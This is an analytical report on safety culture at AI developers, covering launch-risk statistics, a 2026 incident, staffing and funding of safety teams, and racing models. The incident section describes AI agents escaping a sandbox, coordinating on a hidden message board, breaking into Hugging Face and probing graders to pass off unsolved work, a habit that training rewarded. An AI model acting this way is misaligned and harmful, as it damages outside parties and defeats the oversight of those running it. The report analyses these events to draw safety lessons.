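None of the 12 OpenAI launches whose safety reports David Robinson oversaw led to a catastrophe. Suppose that each launch had the same probability p of causing one, and that the launches were independent, so that the result of one did not affect another. The probability of 12 launches without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^12. To find the highest risk compatible with the record at 95% confidence, one looks for the value of p at which so long a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

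(1 − p)^12 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%.

The 22% figure is the highest risk that the record alone can't rule out, not an estimate of the actual risk. Even if the true risk were 5% per launch, which no airline would tolerate, the chance of 12 clean launches would be about 54%. NASA had flown 24 launches without losing a shuttle before *Challenger*, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 12%. A company would need 299 clean launches to bring the limit below 1%. Any confidence beyond what the clean record supports should rest on tests, near misses and an understanding of how the system works.

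The assumption of independence is doubtful, because launches share staff, tests and safeguards, and developers often build one model from the last. A flaw may stay harmless until an unusual condition arises, and 12 launches without that condition are little better evidence of safety than one. None of NASA's earlier flights had shown how the seals would behave at 36°F. Kroll and colleagues describe a related mistake at Boeing, which told regulators that a system's good performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it on the 737 MAX-8. The 737 MAX-8 version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

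The assumption that risk stays constant is harder to defend for AI, because each new model can do more than the previous one. Suppose, for illustration, that the first launch has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and that the risk grows by half with each launch. The first 12 launches would have about a 77% chance of passing without a catastrophe, at an average risk of roughly 2% per launch. If they did, the staff approving the thirteenth could cite 12 launches without a catastrophe, even though the risk would now be 13%.

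Better safeguards could reduce the risk, but nobody can tell from a clean record alone whether the risk is falling. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent further escapes as agents become more capable.

Reward hacking may be an example of normalisation in AI. It occurs when a model gets credit for a task by a route its developers did not intend, such as finding the answers online. Developers have seen this for at least a decade. They fix particular cases and continue training, much as NASA's engineers did with the O-rings. A commentator in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* called AI's habit of cheating on tests "priced-in", meaning that informed people already expected it. Expecting the behaviour is reasonable, but it becomes more dangerous as models become more capable,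 because a strong model may break into a computer to get an answer that a weaker one would only try to look up.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox to contain them. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could fetch software from a service inside the company, and they used that service to escape the sandbox. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

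| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in the service during training, and later used it to reach the internet | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service during a cybersecurity test | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff traced it to the test but advised that the test need not stop |
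| 4–7 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Took it offline, found the intrusion, repaired the known weaknesses and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again, rebuilt the message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not know about the breach |
| 16–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own research systems | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer after it announced a breach, received an alarm on the 19th, connected the two on the 20th and told the public on the 21st |

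The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that outside investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents could already produce the answers to their test without solving the problems. The attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the automatic marking worked, so that they could pass off their answers as properly solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's version of the marking never checked whether the problems had been solved properly, so the attack did not raise the agents' marks.

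Training had probably made such conduct more likely. In one of the training runs that produced the main model, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them when their proper tools failed. Some received rewards for tasks completed this way, which would have reinforced the habit. OpenAI discovered the trend only when it reviewed the agents' written reasoning after the breach.

At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff described the message board and the activity that had begun in May. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that by 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations,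 including governments and universities, about harmful or unexpected activity by its models.

OpenAI shut down the model responsible and stopped training it. It also tightened the barriers between its research systems and the internet, and extended its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning to research work. Under its new rules, staff who receive a severe alarm are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company now trains frontier models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It requires a safety review before a model advances from research to use by employees, and again before public release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe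 enough for a particular use.

### Whether OpenAI had normalised the warnings

OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but staff can miss a warning without having normalised it. To show normalisation, an investigator would need evidence that OpenAI had a standard for containing its agents, that staff recognised a departure from it, and that they judged the departure acceptable because earlier ones had done no harm. The investigator would also want evidence that this acceptance shaped later decisions, such as a message arguing that a test in June could continue because agents had used the board in May without consequences.

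The decision of 27 June comes closest to normalisation. The on-call staff knew that agents were using the service as a message board and to move through the network, and they advised letting the test run. In Vaughan's account of NASA, this would be the step at which reviewers accept a risk. But OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons or the rule they were applying. They may have thought that strange behaviour was normal in a hacking test, which would support the charge of normalisation. They may also have misjudged how far the agents could get, or had no clear authority to stop an expensive test.

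The response of 5 July looks more like an ordinary repair that failed. Responders treated the intrusion as serious and rebuilt the service before testing resumed. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, so anyone who saw them might have concluded that the repair had worked. Within two days of the rebuild, agents had regained access to the internet. Vaughan would probably call the failed attempts a mixed signal, although nothing OpenAI has published shows that staff relied on them.

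Structural secrecy fits the public evidence better. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though one team had seen an agent using it in May and on-call responders had identified it in June. The leaders therefore treated the intrusion as a security fault to patch and missed what it revealed about the models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first treated the later breach the same way. At NASA, by contrast, everyone knew about the O-ring problem and agreed that it was tolerable.

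The executives' reply to the two employees who had emailed them about weak monitoring is harder to classify. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Gary Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, called this a bad choice by a greedy company and compared it to the scandal over the Ford Pinto, a car with a dangerous fuel tank. If he is right, the executives knowingly traded safety for speed, and normalisation is the wrong explanation. But they might equally have thought the risk was small because earlier tests had gone well, and the reported exchange doesn't show which is true.

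The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research couldn't settle this either, because it concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and its agreed scope excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report contained essentially no reasoning by its employees. Vaughan used that kind of evidence to understand NASA. Judging by what is public, OpenAI had clear warnings and failed to act on them adequately. Normalisation is a plausible explanation for the June decision, but nobody outside the company has the documents to prove it.

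### Learning or drift

A more favourable reading is that OpenAI behaved as a healthy organisation should. Careful organisations learn from small failures, and a company that hid or ignored its failures would look better in public but be more dangerous. OpenAI admitted responsibility within about a day of discovering that its agents were connected to the breach. It gave the outside investigators around 1,300 records of agents' activity, including their raw reasoning, which METR called "an excellent precedent". Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that was breached, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. OpenAI's first public statement on the breach (OpenAI, 2026) quotes his view that AI safety "will be solved in the open".

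People in the industry did not treat the breach as normal either. Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered to discuss what to do, and many agreed that companies were building AI too rapidly, according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. But people can be alarmed by a disaster and still be complacent about the small anomalies that precede one. NASA's staff grew used to small anomalies on shuttle flights, though they never thought it acceptable to lose a shuttle.

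Some of the credit is also open to dispute. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Mowshowitz acknowledges that OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it knew, but notes that Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the authorities. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, he argues that better safeguards will not be enough unless developers fix the training that produces such behaviour, which nobody knows how to do. On that view, a company could fix every security hole its agents found and still drift into accepting the underlying problem, because it would be getting used to models that look for holes.

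NASA's history after *Challenger* shows that disclosure and repair do not prove an organisation has learned. The agency recorded all its anomalies, brought astronauts into management, set up a safety office at headquarters and promised to put safety ahead of the schedule. But the activities that the safety offices at its centres oversaw still funded those offices. Budgets fell, successful flights revived the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle, and NASA cut its safety staff again. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch, and the damage destroyed the craft on its return, killing seven more people. Foam had been coming off shuttles for years. A few days after the accident, the programme's manager said "We were comfortable with it" as he held up a piece about the size of the one that had struck the wing and doubted that the foam was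 to blame.

Many people at NASA had believed that the changes after 1986 had made it a completely different agency. OpenAI's staff could come to believe the same about their company, so the reforms it announced in 2026 will show more about its culture after a year or two of deadlines than they do now. To judge the reforms, outsiders would need to know how often agents attempt the same kind of escape per million test runs, under equally good monitoring, and whether repairs prevent only the method used last time. The independent root cause investigations that METR called for, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, would help if the investigators could also read what employees wrote when they decided to continue.

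How the company handles the 30-minute rule may be the most revealing sign. In June, staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule reverses the burden of proof by requiring a pause unless they can show that the alarm is false. It will sometimes halt expensive work unnecessarily, and managers will want to loosen it. Loosening it because the last 20 pauses turned out to be unnecessary would repeat NASA's reasoning about the O-rings. The company will have learned something if managers first find out why the false alarms occurred and check the new threshold against the original one.

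## Money, speed and growth inside a company

OpenAI will lose computing time under its 30-minute rule and may miss launch dates, and AI companies face trade-offs like these every week. Managers settle most of them without mentioning safety culture, when they decide who gets the chips, who gets promoted, when a model must be ready and which applicants to hire. Staff learn from these decisions how much safety matters to the company.

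### Four channels

Computing power is scarce at a frontier developer, and safety research needs it as much as product development does. If a researcher waits three weeks to run a test for deception while a product team's experiment starts the same afternoon, the researcher learns that the company puts product work first. Staffing can also limit safety work. If five people must test every model that five hundred colleagues build, they can check only a sample of what those models do.

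Promotion and pay tend to favour work that managers can see. An engineer can point to a launch and the revenue it earned, but nobody sees the accident that a tester prevented by removing a fault early. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts, strong rewards for the measurable ones can draw effort away from the rest. Shares can give employees another reason to favour speed. Someone who holds $2 million in shares and expects a delay to cut their price by 5% stands to lose $100,000 by recommending one. But an employee who has already sold enough shares to live on can afford to object or resign, so shares that people have yet to earn probably do more to keep them quiet.

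Deadlines do the most harm at the end of a project, when most testing happens. If a company schedules eight weeks to build a model and two to test it, and building overruns by 10% while the launch date stays fixed, the testers lose 40% of their time. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests for the first version of GPT-4o into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful. David Robinson's resignation essay, quoted by Asianet Newsable, described a company in "perpetual sprints", which would leave no time to catch up later.

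Hiring changes a company's culture fastest when the company is growing. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 a year later, so even if nobody had left, more than half had been there for less than a year. Newcomers whose colleagues are also mostly new have few people to learn the culture from. They are likely to rely on what they learned at their last employer, which may have been a company that handled a bad release by apologizing and issuing a patch.

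### Whether a second priority counts

One argument is that ranking safety a close second to the main goal, as many companies would happily say they do, gives it no priority in practice. If launching on time always comes first, safety decides only the cases in which the safer option is just as fast, and these are few because careful testing nearly always takes time. INSAG-4 avoids this problem by making safety an "overriding priority".

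The usual reply is that a leadership team can hold several priorities at once. Paying staff on time is rarely a company's purpose, but well-run companies almost never miss a payday to launch a product sooner. They treat payroll as a fixed requirement and give a finance chief the authority to enforce it. Leaders also make trade-offs by degree, which a strict ranking would not allow. For example, they might accept a two-week delay to investigate a serious warning but not a trivial one.

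A company can protect payroll even when it isn't the first priority, but safety is harder to protect in this way. Payroll has a set date and amount, whereas somebody has to define "enough testing", and the people who define it may be the ones who want to launch. Dividing priorities among executives doesn't fully solve the problem, because disputes between the heads of product and safety go to a chief executive with limited time. Safety can still strongly influence decisions as a second priority if the company sets a minimum in advance and somebody outside the launch team can enforce it. One could check this by looking at the last five times a test threatened a launch date and seeing whether the company moved the date or compromised on the test.

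### What happens to staff who raise ethical concerns

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a 2023 paper by Sanna Ali and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. The obstacles these workers described closely resemble the four channels. They struggled to get attention in workplaces organised around product launches, and they found ethics hard to express in the numbers that managers used to set goals and rewards. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they relied on, so they had to keep finding out who made decisions and winning those people over. Raising a problem therefore became a personal risk, especially for staff from marginalised backgrounds.

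Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many described companies that acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press. People often did the ethics work on top of their normal jobs and got little or no credit for it in performance reviews.

A third study, *It's About Power* (2023), looked beyond specialists. David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who worked in software and interviewed 21, across five continents. Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not get a concern resolved because of their employer's incentives or their own insecure position. The researchers concluded that training people to spot ethical problems was not enough, since many had already spotted them but lacked the power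 to act.

These studies show how a company can employ sincere ethics staff, publish good principles and still launch products much as before. They can't show how common these obstacles are, because the samples are small and people with a grievance may have been more willing to take part. The studies also mostly covered concerns such as bias, privacy and surveillance, and probably few interviewees had worked at a frontier developer.

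### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI made an unusually clear promise about the first channel, computing power. It pledged 20% of its computing power to a new team called Superalignment, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and co-founder, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

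The announcement's wording was open to dispute. It referred to 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured "to date", to be used over four years. This was a fixed amount, so its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. If supply doubled every year, 20% of the first year's supply would be 2.5% of the fourth year's.

The team apparently did not receive even that. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total allocation never came close to 20%. Leike resigned that month, days after Sutskever announced his departure. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, quotes Leike's complaint that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying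 company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, report that Leike also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into broader research. Sam Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

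A more sympathetic explanation, which may well be true, is that ChatGPT had become so popular that every team was short of chips. But a pledge to set aside a share of chips is useful only in a shortage. Superalignment had famous leaders, a public promise and a stated deadline, and still could not get the computing power it needed. It seems to have lacked someone outside the product side who could enforce the allocation, or a public quarterly report of the computing power it received.

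In the same series of posts, Leike told OpenAI's employees that he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed and that he was counting on them, although employees could not decide how the company allocated its chips.

### Later reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since then.

| When | Team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment, on controlling superintelligent systems | OpenAI dissolved it and moved the work into broader research |
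| October 2024 | AGI Readiness, on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI | OpenAI disbanded it and spread its staff among other teams |
| July 2026 | Safety systems, whose work included alignment and tests for dangerous abilities | Its head left, and OpenAI placed safety teams under an executive who also has a research role |
| July 2026 | Preparedness, on catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it, which OpenAI denies |

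Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July 2026. The company's safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team is partly about words. Both sides accept that senior staff now lead separate work on subjects such as biological and cyber risk (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Financial Times treated this as the end of the team. OpenAI replied that the team still exists and that all of these leaders report to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. Constantin writes that nobody appears to have lost a job, but that no single team now sees all of this work. If OpenAI's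 description is right, Jain does see all of it, but one person may find it harder than a team to notice that a biological risk and a cyber risk have a common cause, particularly when the models change every few months.

Reorganising safety work does not necessarily weaken it. A separate safety team may see a model only when it is nearly finished, while safety researchers who work alongside the developers can change how it is trained. An executive who leads both groups can also assign chips to safety without asking another department. This arrangement is risky because the same executive is responsible for both progress and caution, and has to resolve any conflict between them in private. NASA's safety offices had a similar conflict of interest.

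Frequent reorganisation is disruptive even when each new arrangement is sensible. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had to rebuild their contacts every time, and an OpenAI tester who knows which engineer will take a strange result seriously could lose that contact in a similar way. These reports don't show whether the 2026 changes gave safety staff more influence or less. Figures for the safety teams' staff and computing power before and after the changes would help.

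### Anthropic's growth and listing

Seven people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) said the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology, though personal conflicts also played a part. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and the company had a safety team before it had a product. Anthropic is therefore a useful test of whether a company can keep a safety culture it had from the beginning.

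By November 2026, Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq that month, raising $81.3 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The Week's *Anthropic* reports that nearly all the company's staff are now millionaires.

Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A source cited in Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) said that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a farewell letter quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards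 Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and that he had seen this in himself as well as in the organisation.

By one former employee's account, commercial pressure at Anthropic began before the company had thousands of staff or public shareholders. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes eight months in a junior role that ended in 2023, and warns readers not to treat the author's memories as a description of Anthropic in general. Some details suggest a frugal culture. After the office served free sushi one evening, a co-founder wrote that he would have preferred rice and beans. But NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* also recounts Vendrov's doubts about commercial work, such as automating customer support, which was supposed to pay for larger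 models and more research. He recalled thinking, "My gut says we're not doing what matters", though he could not win the arguments with his colleagues.

Anthropic tries to protect its culture through hiring. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task, and one applicant told Axios they were asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Candidates learn from the question what the company says it values, but those who want the job can easily guess the right answer. A better test would be what the same people recommend two years later, when a delay would cost them real money. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* that Amodei said he spends up to 40% of his time making sure the culture is good. That is a large share of a chief executive's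 time, though the figure doesn't show how much of it he spends hearing about problems rather than explaining the mission.

Choosing people for their beliefs can also discourage dissent. In an NDTV opinion column, *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, former employees say that colleagues found it hard to contradict the company's view of existential risk. A workforce that agrees about the danger may act on it faster, but it may also be slow to question the belief that Anthropic must stay at the frontier, the belief most likely to justify cutting a test short.

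Anthropic answers its critics by arguing that commercial success serves safety. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that careful development can succeed and to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". It applies the same idea to recruitment. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) reports that Amodei asks new employees to give the companies they rejected their reasons, expecting that a rival will get "really sick of it" after the fifth time. If rivals do improve their safety to attract staff, Anthropic's growth will have done some good outside the company. That depends on competition between companies, but inside Anthropic the argument makes growth part of the safety mission, so employees can defend almost any commercial decision as a contribution to safety. To guard against this, the company would have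 to say in advance which sales or launches it would give up.

### What Anthropic's ownership structure protects

Public shareholders can't force Anthropic to put profit first by voting out its leaders. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that public shares carry one vote each, while a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by five trustees with no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. If Amodei delayed a model for six months and the share price halved, investors could sell their shares but could not replace him.

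The structure gives much less protection against the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good body for governance but not for AI safety, so its members may not recognise a technical danger that the founders have missed. Each founder had a stake worth roughly $20 billion after the listing. They have pledged to give away 80% of it, which weakens their financial motive but leaves each of them with about $4 billion that depends on the share price.

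The founders' control will also end one day. If fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears. The trust would then matter much more, and so would its members' knowledge of AI.

Investors can also put pressure on a company without voting, because a falling share price makes employees poorer and makes it harder to raise money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Anthropic has to keep growing quickly to pay those bills, so a delayed launch costs it more than it would a company that bought its computing power month by month.

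*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* also quotes a warning in the prospectus that using AI to speed up research may cause the models' abilities to advance faster than the company can develop safety measures. In that case, testers would have to check stronger models in less time. No class of shares can relieve this pressure, and the ownership structure doesn't give a tester who gets a bad result just before a launch the authority to stop it.

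### Resignations as evidence

Much of what outsiders know about these companies comes from people who have left. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib argued that the departures of 2024 were strong evidence that OpenAI had stopped supporting safety work, because the people who left gave up arguably the best place in the world to work on the problem they thought most important. Salib rejected the possibility that their team had become unnecessary, since Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable.

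But the sacrifice was smaller than it looked at the time. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Sutskever started his own company to build safe superintelligence. They left behind OpenAI's models and their colleagues there but continued their work. Someone who moves to a competitor may also have an incentive to think badly of their previous employer, even if the criticism is accurate.

How strongly a resignation counts as evidence of a poor safety culture depends on how often such people would resign from a well-run company. Suppose, for illustration, that a head of safety has a 30% chance of leaving in protest in any year if the company's culture is poor and a 10% chance if it is sound. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of a poor culture to 75% after such a resignation. A protest from somewhere among 5,000 employees is much weaker evidence.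 If each employee of a sound company had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving in public protest in a given year, there would still be a 99% chance of at least one such departure. The seniority and number of the people who leave therefore matter more than how many people read their posts.

By this standard, the departures of Leike and Sharma, who both led safety teams, matter more than that of Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models and left Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon's posts reached over 100 million people overnight. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", but he did not claim that their safety work was fake. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the work was inadequate for the pressure it was under. Coxon also said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they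 expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped.

People also resign for different reasons. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 because of its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, according to Scripps News. Her complaint is reasonable, but it is little evidence of how the company tests for catastrophic risks. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. Counting every departure as a safety resignation would exaggerate the pattern. But OpenAI's exit contracts discouraged criticism until May 2024, so the silence of people who left earlier doesn't show that they were satisfied.

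Companies can cite employee retention as evidence of a good culture. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports a 2025 analysis by the investment firm SignalFire of people hired between 2021 and early 2023. After two years, 80% were still at Anthropic, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic's prospectus puts "regrettable attrition" at 1% for the year to September 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), and the company credits its culture. But a company normally decides for itself which departures it regrets, and because a record stock market listing was approaching, most employees had a strong financial reason to stay whatever they thought of the culture.

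High retention could hide a decline in safety culture. If 20 of a department's 100 employees are worried about safety and 15 of those leave, the worried share falls from 20% to about 6%. The department would look more contented but would have lost most of the people likely to object to a bad decision.

People who stay may share the concerns of those who leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that he was right about the danger, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The two seem to have seen much the same facts and to differ mainly on whether staying helps. That Hubinger wrote this under his own name while employed there is some evidence that Anthropic's staff can speak openly,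 though a senior researcher risks less than a new one.

Few employees are as outspoken, so outsiders need another way to hear from the rest. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, include a section on discussions with employees. These discussions could correct for the bias of hearing from people who chose to leave, if the assessors choose whom to interview, include people outside the safety teams, and keep interviewees' names from managers. After the three dismissals in the autumn, OpenAI's staff may not want to say much until they know whether managers will see their names.

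## Competition between companies and the case for coordination

Jacob Coxon says that worried researchers keep working because they think a competitor would go faster if they stopped. The same reasoning applies to whole companies. A strong safety culture doesn't remove the fear of a careless rival and may increase it. People who want AI companies to improve their safety cultures therefore usually also want coordination, meaning agreement or mutual adjustment among rival developers so that no company loses out by being careful.

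### Two papers on racing

Much of this thinking goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short mathematical paper that models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that won with a safety level of 0.7 would have a 30% chance of causing one.

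How far the teams cut their precautions depends partly on their enmity, e, which measures how much they mind losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who builds a safe AI, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If there are n teams, skill ranges from 0 to μ, and nobody knows how skilled anyone is, every team ends up choosing

safety = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach it by gradually reducing their precautions in response to each other. With μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. If the enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and eliminate the danger, but five teams still have a 60% chance of disaster.

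Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the risk. If the two teams with an enmity of 1 know their own skill, or both teams' skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. Companies that want to reassure each other might therefore do better to publish their safety precautions than their progress.

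*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, examines why companies that would all prefer safer AI might still fail to build it. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators make unsafe products expensive, which is probably why drug companies don't compete by lowering their safety standards. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company is able to pay. Each company may then gain by cutting corners on safety, even though all of them would be better off if none did.

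This argument holds only if coming first is valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that it sometimes isn't, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also pointed out that companies can cooperate on safety and remain competitors. Two developers could agree on a minimum level of testing and still compete for customers on price and model quality.

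### A game with two companies

A small game with invented figures illustrates how culture and trust interact. Two companies each choose to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, they are equally likely to win, but a fast company beats a careful one 80% of the time. The risk of disaster is 5% if a careful company wins and 25% if a fast one does. Each company values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe win at v, which equals 1 minus the enmity parameter in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

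For a fast company facing a careful rival, with v = 0.4, the expected value is

0.8 × 0.75 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.676.

The first part is the chance that the company wins safely. The second is the chance that its rival wins safely, multiplied by how much the company values that outcome.

| Company's choice | Rival's choice | Risk of disaster | Value to the company if v = 0.4 | Value to the company if v = 0.8 |
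|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5% | 0.665 | 0.855 |
| Fast | Careful | 21% | 0.676 | 0.752 |
| Careful | Fast | 21% | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Fast | Fast | 25% | 0.525 | 0.675 |

With v = 0.4, a company does better by going fast whatever its rival does (0.676 against 0.665 if the rival is careful, and 0.525 against 0.43 if it is fast). Both companies therefore go fast and get 0.525 each, although they would have got 0.665 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If only one company is careful, the public isn't much safer either, because the fast company usually wins and the risk of disaster falls only from 25% to 21%.

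With v = 0.8, a company does best to be careful if its rival is careful (0.855 against 0.752), but still does best to go fast if its rival goes fast, though only narrowly (0.675 against 0.67). This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each settle for a hare if they expect the other to leave. Askell and colleagues consider it easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody gains by betraying a partner who cooperates.

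Safety culture can turn the first game into the second, because staff who mainly want AI to go well will value a rival's safe success more than staff who mainly want to win. But the companies still need some trust in each other to reach the good outcome. At v = 0.8, a company should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 5% chance that its rival will be careful too. At v = 0.5, it would need to be about 81% sure. Being careful is the better choice regardless of what the rival does only if v is above roughly 0.82.

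Culture also affects how honestly a company estimates the risk. Suppose that v is 0.8 but managers have persuaded themselves that going fast carries a 10% risk of disaster instead of 25%. Going fast then appears better whether the rival holds back (0.872 against 0.855) or goes fast too (0.81 against 0.766). A good record of past launches could easily mislead managers in this way, and they would then start a race without wishing anybody harm.

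Governments can make being careful the better choice without improving anyone's motives. A penalty of 0.1 for going fast, on the same scale, would do this even at v = 0.4. Real companies also compete repeatedly, so each can reward a rival's care or retaliate for its haste, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress could remove this advantage by making the race more like a single round. If they are right, companies should try to reach an agreement before AI speeds up its own development.

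### Anthropic withdraws a promise

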